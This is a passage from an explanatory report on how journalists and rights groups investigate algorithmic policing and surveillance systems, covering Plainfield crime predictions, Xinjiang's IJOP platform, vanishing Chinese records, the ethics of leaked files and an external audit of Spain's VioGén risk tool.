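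| | Robbery and aggravated assault | Burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 5,722 | 10,141 |
| Reported crimes | 139 | 116 |
| Reported crimes that matched a prediction | 20 (14%) | 8 (7%) |
| Predictions that matched a reported crime | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Expected from random squares | about 0.05% | about 0.04% |

The 0.6 percent is 32 correct predictions out of 5,722. Some predictions overlapped, so there were more correct predictions than matching crimes. Across all types of crime, fewer than 100 predictions were correct, or less than half a percent, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023).

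The low rate was partly unavoidable. The software made 5,722 predictions for 139 crimes, so even if each crime had matched one prediction, only 2.4 percent of the predictions would have been correct. An operator that asks for 80 squares a day in a city with about one relevant crime a day will mostly send officers to places where no such crime happens, however good the model is.

For robberies and assaults, the software seems to have done better than The Markup suggested when it wrote that the software did "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map". Plainfield covers about six square miles, enough for roughly 465 of the enlarged squares, and people reported an average of 0.22 robberies and assaults per shift. A square chosen at random would therefore have been right about once in 2,100 tries. The software was right once in 179, or about 12 times as often. For burglary, it was right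 only about twice as often as a random choice. The estimate ignores differences between day and night, but these are unlikely to account for a factor of 12.

Beating random squares is easy, however, because crime is concentrated. The Markup cites a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents over 14 years occurred on 4.5 percent of the city's blocks. Those blocks had 11 times the average number of incidents, so officers who kept to them would have done about as well, relative to chance, as the software did with robberies. The comparison is loose, since it involves another city and the blocks were identified in hindsight. But it fits a 2019 thesis by Elgin's police chief, Ana Lalley, in which she wrote that many officers believed their own predictions were similar to the software's.

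The match rate would still be low if unreported crimes were counted. If victims reported only 41 percent of violent crimes, and the unreported ones matched predictions equally often, the rate for robberies and assaults would rise from 0.6 to about 1.4 percent. A larger uncertainty is whether Plainfield was typical. Lalley wrote that the company had warned Elgin that the software might not work well in places with little crime. Los Angeles received about a thousand predictions a day and had far more crime, so its rate could have been very different.

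The company, by then called Geolitica, did not respond to the findings. Its website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who recalled a robbery ten feet from a predicted location. That may well have happened, since 20 robberies and assaults matched a prediction, but the anecdote leaves out the thousands of predictions that failed. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which hired its engineers, was moving Geolitica's customers to a similar product of its own but said it had not bought the prediction code.

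### What holding the model adds

In 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and Wired published an investigation of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. They had obtained the model and could run it, so they avoided several of the problems in Chicago and Florida.

A researcher who can run a model can choose which cases to test, rather than relying on the people who happen to appear in a dataset. In Norhaven, a researcher could enter a 30-year-old with one arrest and no warning letter, then the same person with a letter and no arrest, and see which input raises the score. Changing only the person's age would show whether its effect is a straight line or a curve. The researcher could also run as many tests as necessary on rare cases, such as the very young and very old defendants who were scarce in the COMPAS data. An undocumented step,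 such as Chicago's adjustment for people arrested together, would still affect the results if it was part of the model file and the researcher had the data it needed.

Running the model does not show how often it is wrong. To learn that, a researcher needs to know which welfare recipients had broken the rules, and a city normally finds out only about those it investigates. If officials investigate 1,000 people with high scores and find violations in 200 cases, 80 percent of those flags were wrong. Violations among people with low scores remain unknown unless the city also investigates some of them, ideally chosen at random.

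## How reliable have reconstructions from outside proved?

Outsiders can check a reconstruction against evidence that emerges later, but rarely against the original, because they seldom get to run the model. The IJOP is a good test because new sources kept appearing for seven years after Human Rights Watch first described it in 2018. Most of the organization's early account has held up. The main danger has been mistaking an accurate description of one part of the system for a description of the whole.

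### Data and suppliers

In February 2018 Human Rights Watch listed the IJOP's data sources as cameras, wifi sniffers, checkpoints and several kinds of official record. Later evidence has mostly added to this list. Analysis of the app added electricity meters and parcels, and Human Rights Watch also found local government reports of two more apps that supplied data to the platform, one for home visits and one for data on migrant workers. Human Rights Watch (2020) added databases of second-hand cars. A notice from the regional commerce department described identity card readers and cameras in every car-trading hall. The first list was incomplete, as is likely when the evidence is a few purchase notices and reports, but none of the later sources contradicts it.

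In 2018 Human Rights Watch distinguished the IJOP from a county platform that tracked fertilizer purchases and from research by CETC and the police on detecting unusual electricity use. The app turned out to have an alert for electricity, but none of its missions or person types involved fertilizer. Nobody could have told from the 2018 material which idea the developers would adopt, so the caution was justified.

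The question of who built the IJOP has become more complicated. Besides Landasoft and the two CETC subsidiaries already linked to the platform and its app, a third subsidiary, the camera maker Hikvision, won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment. "IJOP" may therefore be a name for several companies' products joined together.

The name IJOP is also used outside Xinjiang. According to a procurement document from January 2020, CETC built an IJOP in Yinchuan, the capital of the Ningxia region, for 281 million renminbi. Findings about the Xinjiang system may not hold for the one in Ningxia, and Human Rights Watch said it was unclear how officials there used it.

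### How simple are the rules?

In May 2019, Human Rights Watch inferred from the app that much of the IJOP consisted of simple if-then rules. That November, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published the China Cables, which included four secret bulletins from June 2017. In them, Xinjiang's security command passed the platform's findings to local officials.

ICIJ's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2019) reports 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account at least three times since September 2015. *Bulletin No. 2* counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. A clerk with access to the right databases could have produced either list with a short query. The account rule has an explicit threshold, which analysts could not get from the app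 because the server made the comparisons.

*Bulletin No. 14* describes a more elaborate system. The platform attached tags with different "harmful weights" to people, and one person could have many. Officials were to choose between criminal detention, "education and training" and milder measures according to those weights. Belonging to a group whose members had tags could also raise a person's risk level. The platform thus combined simple conditions into something like a score, although the bulletin does not give the weights. The inference from the app was correct but incomplete, and the words "much of" allowed for this.

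Stronger claims about the IJOP's intelligence have less support. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents, told ICIJ that the platform replaced human judgement with artificial intelligence, and called it a "cybernetic brain". But recognising a genuine Chinese document takes different expertise from knowing how software works, and ICIJ wrote that the algorithm was unknown. Nureli Abliz, the former government engineer whom Kang interviewed, said that technology companies had told the government their software was perfect, a claim he called "a myth".

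The evidence favours crude rules, some of them weighted, but the bulletins cannot rule out a more sophisticated model. ICIJ obtained numbers 2, 9, 14 and 20, so 16 of the first 20 are missing. Officials writing for their subordinates also had reason to pick findings that were easy to explain. A trained model might have run on another part of the platform without appearing in these four documents.

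### From a flag to a camp

When Human Rights Watch first reported that the IJOP helped select people for detention, it relied heavily on two witnesses who had seen the platform generate lists. *Bulletin No. 14* later gave figures for the four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, covering the week of 19 to 25 June 2017.

| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Criminally detained | Share held |
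|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Total given | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 67% |

The figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the total given. A digit is probably wrong in the original or in ICIJ's translation. Correcting any one of the four figures by 200 would barely change the pattern.

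These numbers strongly confirm that a flag often led to detention, though the rate varied widely by prefecture. Authorities in Hotan detained more than nine in ten of the people flagged there, while authorities in Kizilsu detained fewer than one in three. The platform may have flagged different kinds of people in each prefecture, which would explain some of the gap. But such a large gap is hard to explain if the platform had taken over the decision from officials.

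Zenz's later count from the Xinjiang Police Files seems to suggest the opposite, since more than half of the people detained or imprisoned in Konasheher county had no IJOP recommendation on file. But both findings can be true. If the platform flags 100 people, and police detain 67 of them and another 80 to fill a quota, then most flagged people are detained, yet 54 percent of the detainees had no flag. The IJOP could therefore have sent many people to camps without having sent most of the people held there.

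The weekly figure is also a poor basis for an annual estimate. Multiplying it by 52 gives about 1.27 million people, but that week was probably busier than usual, since it followed a senior official's instruction to send more data to the prefectures.

According to the bulletin, officials were "temporarily unable" to detain 5,508 people, more than one in five of those flagged. They reported that some people had moved away, some phones were registered under false names, and some documents belonged to dead people and were being used by someone else. Many of these flags evidently pointed to the wrong person or to nobody. The security command called such cases "risks within risks" and ordered officials to search harder. Because it treated failed matches as a sign of greater danger, it is unlikely to have kept a record of false positives.

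### Where ethnicity enters

Human Rights Watch found in 2019 that the IJOP collected data on everyone in Xinjiang and that, apart from some religious activities, most of the behaviour the IJOP app treated as suspicious was "ethnic- and religion-neutral". Kang reported in 2025 that officials there often used 100-point scores with deductions for being Uyghur. The two accounts probably describe different steps in the same process, although they appear to conflict.

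In 2017, Radio Free Asia's *China Launches Racial Profiling Campaign to Assess Uyghurs’ Security Risk* described an example of the scoring, a form on which a neighbourhood committee in Urumqi graded 13 residents. Everyone started with 100 points and lost 10 for each of ten categories that applied. The categories included being Uyghur, being between 15 and 55, being unemployed, holding a passport, praying daily and having visited any of 26 listed countries. The committee classed people with 80 points or more as "safe", those with 50 to 70 as "average" and those below 50 as "unsafe".

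The ten-point deduction for ethnicity could change a person's rating. Someone who fitted five other categories would score 50 and be "average", while a Uyghur who fitted the same five would score 40 and be "unsafe". But all 13 people on this form were Uyghur, so the deduction lowered every score equally. The choice of whom to grade mattered more, because the form's title referred to non-Han residents, so the committee had excluded the Han, China's majority, before scoring anyone.

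The form does not mention the IJOP. Its categories also omit beards, which are on Kang's list, so if both accounts are accurate, there must have been at least one other version of the scoring. But there is some evidence connecting the form to the IJOP. In 2018 Human Rights Watch described another form from 2017, which a businessman in Urumqi had to fill in for the IJOP. He had to say how often he prayed, whether he had visited any of 26 sensitive countries and whether he was Uyghur, which covered three of the committee's ten categories. He also had to say whether the IJOP had already flagged him.

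Cure53 reproduced a database table from the app with a column called "NATION", which probably holds a person's ethnic group, since official English in China often calls ethnic groups "nationalities". This suggests that the app could store ethnicity, but not that the server used it to flag anyone. One of Human Rights Watch's witnesses saw actual records on a computer in a neighbourhood office, with details of "every Uyghur in that district", including whether the authorities trusted them.

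In Kang's account, administrators calculated the scores only after Landasoft's software had tagged people. This suggests that the platform flagged people largely for their behaviour, and that local officials then took ethnicity into account when they judged those people. No published document traces one person through all these steps, so this is only the most likely explanation.

Criteria that don't mention ethnicity can also affect ethnic groups unequally. Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist, told AP that the IJOP flagged her in 2018 for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. A rule about foreign travel can fall hardest on people with family across the border. Where equipment is placed can have a similar effect. Shawan county, for example, planned facial recognition cameras for its mosques.

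Guards can also make a system's data depend on ethnicity. ChinaFile's *‘Because There Were Cameras, I Didn’t Ask Any Questions’* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student at the University of Washington, set off an alarm when she scanned her identity card at a shopping mall in 2019. Outside her police precinct, she was supposed to pretend she had forgotten her card and act like a wealthy Han student who couldn't be bothered with security. If guards wave through people who seem to be Han, the system collects less data on them, even if its rules are neutral.

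Human Rights Watch is confident that all of the more than 2,000 detainees on the Aksu List are Uyghurs, although Uyghurs make up only 80 percent of the area's population. If officials had detained people without regard to ethnicity or religion, about 400 should have belonged to other groups. The list gives an idea of the combined effect of the rules, the checkpoints and the officials' decisions, but it can't show which of these produced the difference. Officials may also have kept a separate list of other detainees. Even so, the app's neutral criteria would have been a badly misleading guide to who went to the camps.

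### Plans, promises and old versions

Several errors in the IJOP case recur in work on other systems, including mistaking plans for practice. According to The China Project's *China's invasive surveillance state is not yet a panopticon*, a summary of ChinaFile's research, authorities in at least 998 Chinese counties, a third of the total, bought surveillance equipment in 2019. But ChinaFile found that officials were still shopping for technology to connect separate local systems, and called the result an "unfinished patchwork" that might lose sight of someone at a county line. The purchases alone could therefore wrongly suggest a network able to follow anyone anywhere.

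A detail in the IJOP app suggests that the platform was not connected to its counterparts elsewhere. When the system loses track of someone, the officer can answer that the person "has left Xinjiang". Human Rights Watch reasoned that a connected platform would already have had this information. The inference is sensible, though it applies only to 2017, and a connection might have existed but worked badly.

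Official statements of intent continue to appear. *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (Mei, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, examines how Chinese security officials understand "intelligentization", the integration of AI into internal security work, and what they want it to solve. Such research is good evidence of officials' aims, but investigators need records or witnesses from a county police station to find out which systems are working there.

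Investigators can also mistake a sales claim for evidence of performance. In March 2016 CETC announced that it had won a contract for a program that would predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. Twenty months later, its subsidiary's app was sending officers to ask why a household had used so much electricity. The Xinjiang police publicized two crimes that they said the IJOP had helped to solve, one involving a petty thief and the other an unlawful financial transaction. Neither would show that the platform could predict an attack.

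Old evidence may describe a system that has since changed. The IJOP app dates from November 2017, but the official Human Rights Watch interviewed in 2019 said the arrests had lasted only until mid-2018. Government reports from 2018 and 2019 describe other uses of the platform's data, such as vetting applicants for police jobs and poverty relief. In Turpan, officials used it to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to work in distant factories. A description of the IJOP based only on the app would already have missed these uses when Human Rights Watch published it.

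People can easily mistake a leaked sample for the whole. The Urumqi form covers 13 residents of one neighbourhood. Radio Free Asia did well to call local offices, where an official said that various committees in the district had submitted similar lists over the previous two to three weeks. This extends the finding to part of the city, but it is far from showing that officials across Xinjiang used the same categories and thresholds. The absence of beards from the form is a reason to think they did not.

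### When two sources are really one

Investigators can avoid many of these errors by comparing sources, but only if the sources are independent. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. A source then supports the claim, and the investigator judges that such a source would be five times as likely to do so if the claim were true. The rule for updating is:

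new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

The odds rise to 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. A second, independent source of the same strength raises them to 25 to 1, or 96 percent. But if the second source merely repeats the first, it would have supported the claim whether or not the claim was true, so the odds stay at 5 to 1. The chance that the claim is false then stays at about 17 percent rather than falling to 4.

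Suspected copying removes most of the benefit of a second source. Suppose each source, working independently, supports a claim 50 percent of the time when it is true and 10 percent of the time when it is false. If there is an even chance that the second source copied the first, it will agree with the first 75 percent of the time when the claim is true and 55 percent of the time when it is false. Its support then raises the odds that the claim is true only from 5 to 1 to about 6.8 to 1, or a probability of 87 percent.

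Several studies of Xinjiang share a source. Human Rights Watch (2023) and The Intercept used the same leaked database, and the Xinjiang Documentation Project's collection of police reports came from The Intercept's investigation. AP's investigation may not be independent either, because Yael Grauer, whom Kang credits with obtaining the Landasoft emails, had also obtained the Urumqi police reports for The Intercept. The material may differ, but a mistake about where Landasoft's files came from could affect both investigations. A better check is AP's interviews with former officials and engineers, who had their own knowledge of the system.

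Some figures and documents also appear in more than one report. The Associated Press and ICIJ's bulletin both give a total of 24,412 people, so they should count as one source for that number. An earlier AP report described a scoring document from the Hebei Road West neighbourhood in Urumqi, obtained by activists in the United States, which is almost certainly the form that Radio Free Asia had already described. An official confirmed to Radio Free Asia that the committee had prepared the form and that his own office had stamped it, which is stronger corroboration than a second news report about it.

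The app and *Bulletin No. 14* are a better example of independent support. One of the app's categories covers people related to someone who uses a dead person's identity documents. In the bulletin, officials complain that some people flagged are dead and that others are using their documents. Such an odd detail is unlikely to appear in both by chance. A forger could have copied it, because Human Rights Watch published its list of categories six months before ICIJ published the bulletins. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". But Mulvenon found that they matched the official templates for classified documents in every respect, so a forger would have needed to know those templates well.

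### Which evidence for which claim

A source's reliability depends on the claim it is used to support. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a study of surveillance supply chains in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong, Kondi (2026) prefers government records to victims' testimony because the records document the state's own purchasing decisions. That is the right choice for studying suppliers, but testimony has been a better source on what happened to the people a system flagged. Human Rights Watch's witnesses described lists of people to detain 21 months before ICIJ published official figures, whereas the purchase notices mentioned only "checks and control".

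Claims about a system's accuracy are the hardest to support. The best evidence comes from comparing the system's outputs with a separate record of events, as The Markup did in Plainfield, but no such record can exist for people detained over what they might do.

Each rating below is for a single authentic source of that kind, without corroboration. "Use" includes what happened to the people affected.

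| Evidence | Existence | Supplier | Data used | Rule | Use | Number affected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase records | Fair; strong for upgrades | Strong | Fair | Weak | Weak | Weak | None |
| Client software | Strong | Fair; strong with a matching certificate | Strong for what officials enter | Fair | Weak | None | None |
| Leaked internal files | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair | Strong | Fair | Weak |
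| Disclosed records | Strong | Strong | Fair | Weak | Fair | Fair | Fair if they include test results |
| Outputs | Strong | Weak | Fair | Fair | Weak | Strong for flags | Strong with a separate record of events |
| Testimony | Fair | Weak | Fair | Weak | Strong for individual cases | Weak | Weak |

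## What can block this work or make it harmful?

Much of the Chinese evidence came from websites that anyone abroad could once open. In 2017 officials in Xinjiang were still posting tenders for building work in re-education camps, sometimes with the camp's address. The investigative journalism group Bellingcat's guide *The Challenges of Conducting Open Source Research on China* (2023) quotes the anthropologist Darren Byler as saying that such documents were available until about 2019 and that almost all have since been erased. Byler thinks officials delete records on a subject after someone has published about it. If so, publishing a finding may lead officials to delete the evidence for it.

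### Records that vanish or won't open

*The increasing challenge of obtaining information from Xi's China*, a 2024 study by the Berlin research institute MERICS, measured part of the decline in access to information from China. Chinese policy documents carry serial numbers, so a gap in the published sequence indicates a missing document. By this method, China's cabinet published 88 percent of top-level documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. The gaps show how many documents are missing, but not their contents.

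Documents also disappear after publication. In July 2023 MERICS tested 3,863 links to official documents from 2021, and 78 percent still worked. Most failed because the websites were down or had been rebuilt. In 2 percent of cases the website worked as before and only the document was gone. Some deletions were clearly political. After foreign researchers used census data as evidence of abuses in Xinjiang, local governments in Hotan, Hami and Tacheng took down reports containing population figures, then reposted them without the sensitive parts.

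Court records have shrunk faster. The number of cases published in the official database fell by 63 percent between 2020 and 2022. Even in 2017, only about half of all cases appeared there, and courts in western China published less than those in the richer east, so it is unsurprising that Human Rights Watch found no verdicts for the 20 people it looked up from the Aksu List.

A record can also stay online but be inaccessible from abroad. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tried to open all 13,508 official Chinese government websites in November 2025, using home internet connections in 14 places. Brussee found that 91.3 percent loaded from Shanghai, about two-thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from each of the other eleven places.

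Roughly half of China's government websites failed to load from outside the mainland, but most of these failures were probably not deliberate blocking. Between 38 and 40 percent of requests timed out. Brussee traced one from the Netherlands that reached China quickly and then bounced between cities until it failed, which suggests a bottleneck. Time-outs were also rare in Xinjiang and Tibet, where a deliberate policy would probably have started. Explicit blocking affected 8.3 percent of the websites when tested from the United States, or perhaps 10.5 percent if some of those that timed out were also blocking visitors.

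That smaller group includes some important sources. One blocking method stops foreign computers from finding a website's address. Tibet's government used it more than any other provincial-level government, and some Xinjiang websites used it too. The Supreme People's Court has blocked foreign visitors from its Chinese-language website since September 2023. The court also ran the blacklist that Human Rights Watch compared with the Aksu List in 2020, so researchers abroad may no longer be able to repeat that check.

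MERICS had earlier found that 74 percent of 517 government websites were reachable from abroad. Brussee's figure of under half doesn't show a drop from that level, because MERICS tested the most visited websites and Brussee tested all of them. Brussee also co-wrote the MERICS study, so the studies are not fully independent. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) reported in June that the websites of the Central Party School and three ministries had become unreachable from many places abroad. Li writes for The Epoch Times, which strongly opposes the Communist Party, but anyone with a foreign internet connection can test the claim.

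Brussee's evidence about motives is circumstantial. Inspectors can fail a local website for leaking secrets but don't have to test whether it loads abroad, so local officials have a reason to block foreign visitors and little reason not to. One website in Zhejiang province displayed a notice to foreign visitors that their address had been blocked over a "suspected attack", even when that address had never connected to it before.

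Outside researchers can still obtain recent Chinese procurement records. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), from the American research group C4ADS, draws on contracts dated as late as January 2026.

### What archives can save

Missing records can mislead researchers if some kinds are more likely to be deleted than others. Suppose a county has posted 100 notices for traffic cameras and 100 for cameras in mosques. A random loss of half would leave about 50 of each, so researchers could still trust the proportions. But if a newspaper reports on the mosque cameras, officials might delete 90 of those notices, while a website update removes 10 of the traffic notices. A researcher who arrived later would find 90 traffic notices and 10 mosque notices, and might conclude that the county cared mostly about traffic. ChinaFile suspects that something similar happened to its Xinjiang notices.

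Archived copies can keep records available if someone makes them in time. ChinaFile hosts the Shawan feasibility study and a list of religious sites in a Ningxia county where officials planned to put up flagpoles. Archives can also show when access changed. Brussee used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, to trace consistent blocking by Anhui province to October 2022.

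An archive holds only what somebody saved, and people tend to save what already seems important. Chinese websites are also hard to copy. When Bellingcat tested common archiving tools, some recorded only a pop-up asking the visitor to register, and others made the user solve a new CAPTCHA for every page. Many researchers use screenshots instead, but some of these stay on one person's laptop, where nobody else can check them.

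Archives can fail. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese researchers say internet archives are fast disappearing* reported in 2024 that a Peking University archive of 2.5 billion "permanently saved" pages no longer loaded.

The Internet Archive has also saved far fewer copies of some pages. Nieman Lab's *Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet after a “breakdown” in archiving projects* counted 1.2 million copies of 100 news homepages between January and mid-May 2025, but only 148,628 over the next four and a half months. The daily average for each homepage fell from about 89 copies to about 11. Nieman Lab found a similarly large drop for the homepages of US federal agencies. The archive may have barely visited some websites, though an average of 11 copies a day would be plenty for a page that changes once a week.

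American records are also at risk for other reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that the archive lost much information when the government deleted federal websites. News publishers have also begun to block the archive, fearing that AI companies will use it to copy their articles. According to DW, at least 241 outlets block it, including those owned by USA Today's parent company, even though USA Today had used the archive to show that ICE was withholding information about its detention policy.

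### Apps that give less away

The IJOP app was unusually easy to study because it was publicly available and its code kept the programmers' names for its screens. According to a memo quoted in Cure53's report on BXAQ, the border app also known as Fengcai, BXAQ was on the same server as the IJOP app and the phone-search app Jingwang Weishi. Much of what outsiders learned from Xinjiang's police apps may therefore have come from one server that someone left open. Travellers carried the border app out of China on their phones, but if the operator had put the IJOP app behind a password, researchers would have needed an official's help to get it.

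Developers can also hide an app's code with a packer, a tool that encrypts the code until the app runs and can shut the app down if it detects an analyst's software. Asghari and Zhao (2025), in *To Unpack or Not to Unpack*, examined 12,341 Android apps and found packers in nearly half of the 7,913 from Chinese app stores, a much higher share than among the rest. They found existing analysis tools largely ineffective against these protections. The study covered apps in public stores, so the share of police apps that use packers could be higher or lower. A packer doesn't show that an app does anything sinister, since companies use them to stop competitors from copying their code.

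Moving functions to the server would be a bigger obstacle. Some of the IJOP app's screens already stayed blank without a login, though Cure53 could still read the code behind them. A developer could have the server send every form only after an officer logged in, so that a copy of the app would reveal little about what officers record. If the server also accepted only registered phones, a leaked password would not be enough to get in. Developers have innocent reasons to design apps this way, such as changing a form without updating thousands of phones.

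### Legal risk

Chinese authorities now see a collection of public documents as a possible leak of secrets. In 2022 the cabinet called for officials to prevent leaks "caused by data aggregation", and regulations in 2024 addressed the same risk. Brussee notes that information in China can be a state secret without being labelled as one, as long as it could relate to national security. The authorities might therefore treat 76,000 individually harmless procurement notices as sensitive once somebody puts them in a database.

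MERICS writes that China's amended Anti-Espionage Law appears to target people who find creative ways around the access restrictions. It's unclear how far the law covers academic or journalistic research, but that uncertainty alone may deter anyone who has to live in China or travel there. *China Monitor #1*, a bulletin from the US Congress's commission on China (CECC), reports that Beijing had prevented a US Commerce Department employee from leaving the country since April 2025. The bulletin doesn't link this to research, but the case shows that foreign visitors can be stopped from going home.

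The risk is greatest for Chinese citizens and people with family in China. Many Chinese websites require a local phone number, and since 2019 buying a SIM card has required a face scan as well as identity papers. Anyone who logs in with that number reveals their identity to the website. WeChat sometimes asks an existing user to vouch for a new account, so a researcher who opens one may expose that user to scrutiny.

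Outside China, an investigator's legal risk depends on the country and on what the investigator did. Laws on computer misuse, copyright, official secrets and personal data may apply quite differently to studying a copy of an app, downloading files from an unprotected server and working from leaked documents.

### When checking a record endangers someone

Asking the person a record describes is often the most convincing way to verify it, but may also be the most dangerous. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told Bellingcat that authorities in Xinjiang and Tibet detain people for any connection abroad. The IJOP flagged one woman on the Aksu List over calls from a foreign number, so a reporter who phoned a detainee's home to check the list could have caused someone else to be flagged for the same reason.

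Relatives abroad are safer to contact, but they often know less, and speaking may have consequences for their families. Lobsang Gyatso Sither of the Tibet Action Institute told Bellingcat that the authorities pressured the families and friends of activists, and that some Tibetans who used to receive a lot of information had stopped sharing it. So a lack of testimony from a town is poor evidence that nothing happened there. Human Rights in China describes hackers who posed as activists and journalists, so people have good reason to distrust a genuine reporter.

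Investigators can protect people by leaving out identifying details. In its study of the IJOP app, Human Rights Watch (2019) changed every interviewee's name and withheld their ethnicity, where they came from and where the interview took place. Such precautions make the work harder to check.

| Precaution | Whom or what it protects | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding interviewees' origin and ethnicity | Witnesses and their families | A way to compare how officials treated different ethnic groups |
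| Rounding the Urumqi phone-search figures | The person who leaked the database | An exact match with any other copy |
| Withholding the analysis of recordings from an Aksu camp | The person who sent them | A chance to repeat the location check |
| Keeping search methods secret | Future access to the records | A way to judge what the search missed |

Rounding figures withholds the least information from readers. A police database grows every day, so an exact count might show when someone copied it, and the police could then look up who had access. Readers can still calculate nearly the same percentages from the rounded figures. Withholding ethnicity is a greater loss, because one of the main questions about the IJOP is whether it treated ethnic groups differently. Anonymity can also lead readers to count the same witness twice. Human Rights Watch avoided this problem by stating that the former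 residents quoted in its 2019 study had spoken to it for a report the year before.

Sceptics are hardest to convince when researchers keep their search methods secret, but publishing the methods may lead the authorities to cut off access. ChinaFile's Jessica Batke told Bellingcat, "There is no good answer to this problem." Researchers can reduce the problem by letting another team inspect the material privately, as Turquoise Roof does with its description of the Tibetan police database. This check is most useful when the second team has no stake in the result, but the people who hold the material usually choose who sees it.

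### Using stolen files

Publishing stolen police data can harm the people in it. Nobody asked the detainees in the Xinjiang Police Files for consent, either when the police photographed them or when a hacker stole the pictures. Publication also repeats the police's accusations. If an official called someone an extremist to fill a quota, that label may now come up whenever an employer searches for the person's name. Even if the person objects, nobody can recall the copies.

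Publicity may also encourage more break-ins, including by people who want to plant a forgery among genuine files, as happened to David Satter. Rights groups have secrets too, just as police do, and their interview notes would be just as interesting to a hostile government. Journalists who treat theft as irrelevant whenever the contents are newsworthy would find it hard to object if someone published those notes.

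The public-interest case is strongest when there is no lawful way to get the information. A leaked bulletin revealed how many people the IJOP had flagged in a week and how many of them the police had detained, which no Chinese court or disclosure law would have made the police reveal. Families abroad have also learned from leaked files what happened to missing relatives, and the CECC's bulletin brought the blueprints that a whistleblower had taken out of China to the attention of Congress. But in Chicago, the *Sun-Times* obtained the police department's list through a records request, so stealing it would have been much harder to defend.

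Both arguments apply to some parts of a leak more than others. Journalists can publish a supplier's contract, or a rule that deducts points for being Uyghur, without identifying any detainee. Human Rights Watch described what police found on 1,400 phones in Urumqi without naming their owners. Photographs are more difficult. Blurring the faces would have protected the detainees, but it would also have prevented Qasim from recognising his former cellmate.

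A family looking for a missing son also needs to find his name in the records, and percentages don't help with that. An organization could keep the names private and answer relatives one at a time. It would then have to distinguish relatives from officials posing as them, and asking for proof of identity would give it another set of sensitive records to protect.

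## Could these methods serve as external audits of high-risk AI?

High-risk AI refers to systems whose use can seriously affect people's safety or rights. In the European Union's AI Act, the term is also a legal category that carries set duties and covers many police uses. An auditor compares a system with a standard and reports whether it passes. Journalists and rights groups usually want to find out what a system does and to whom, and their methods are better suited to that than to auditing.

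### What an audit requires

The Markup's test of crime predictions in Plainfield came close to an audit, but without an agreed minimum standard, nobody could say that the software had failed. The reporters also had no power to make anyone act on the result.

An audit has seven requirements, including a pass mark and the power to act on the result. Outside investigations meet some of them much better than others.

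| Requirement | How outside investigations measure up |
|---|---|
| A defined system and version | Good for a copy of an app, which has a version number. Poor for rules on a server, which the operator can change unseen |
| Criteria stated in advance | Usually missing |
| Sufficient access | Depends on luck, such as a leak or an open server |
| Independence | Good with respect to the operator, though many investigators also campaign on the subject |
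| Repeatable tests | Good for blocked websites and published data. Poor when investigators must protect a source |
| A chance for the operator to reply | Common, but operators often ignore it |
| Consequences | Rare. American agencies did correct their figures on national security letters after researchers reported mismatches |

### An audit without the data

In most of Spain, when a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner, police use a program called VioGén to estimate how likely he is to attack her again. In *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), the auditing organization Eticas and the Ana Bella Foundation, a network of survivors, set out to assess the program without the cooperation of the Interior Ministry, which runs it. Eticas calls this an adversarial audit.

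An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and the program adds up their weights. In version 4.0 of the form, a total of 9.353 or less meant "unappreciated" risk, and a total above 21.886 meant at least "medium" risk, the level at which a woman is entitled to police protection. One wrong answer could therefore leave a woman near that threshold without police protection. Officers may raise the rating but not lower it, and a 2014 study found that they left it unchanged 95 percent of the time.

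Eticas first approached the ministry in 2018 and got a meeting only after a member of parliament stepped in. Eticas offered a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén, but the ministry never accepted and refused to share the data used to build and test the system. Juan José López-Ossorio, the psychologist in charge, told AlgorithmWatch for *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* that the formula was a "simple algorithm" but would not disclose it exactly. The developers had published a good deal about the design, including the thresholds, so Eticas mainly lacked the women's scores and information about what happened to the women afterwards.

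For its external audit of VioGén, Eticas used interviews with 31 women the system had rated, a survey of seven lawyers, and court records of women killed by their partners.

The interviews produced the most useful findings. More than 80 percent of the women described problems with the questionnaire. Some had to answer it in shock, straight after an attack, and one had an anxiety attack and went to hospital. Another thought the score set the distance in a restraining order. A migrant woman said police in one city had refused her complaint and told her to go back to her country. Police in another city accepted it, and VioGén rated her risk as high. An auditor with only the code would have missed all of this, because these problems arise before the program calculates anything.

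The analysis of homicides is much weaker. Eticas found 126 women killed between 2009 and 2019 who had previously reported violence to the police. The court records showed whether the women had a protection order, but not their VioGén scores. Eticas therefore counted the 71 women without an order as cases that VioGén had missed, and the 55 with one as cases in which the protection was insufficient.

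Judges decide on protection orders, and VioGén's rating is only one factor they consider. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* describes a woman in Benalmádena whom VioGén rated at medium risk in January 2025. A court refused her a restraining order, and three weeks later she died in a fire at her home. Police arrested her former partner over the fire. Because she had no order, Eticas's method would have counted her as rated below medium. Eticas acknowledges that its data reflect judges' decisions as well as the algorithm's, but it still uses the term "risk scores" in its findings.

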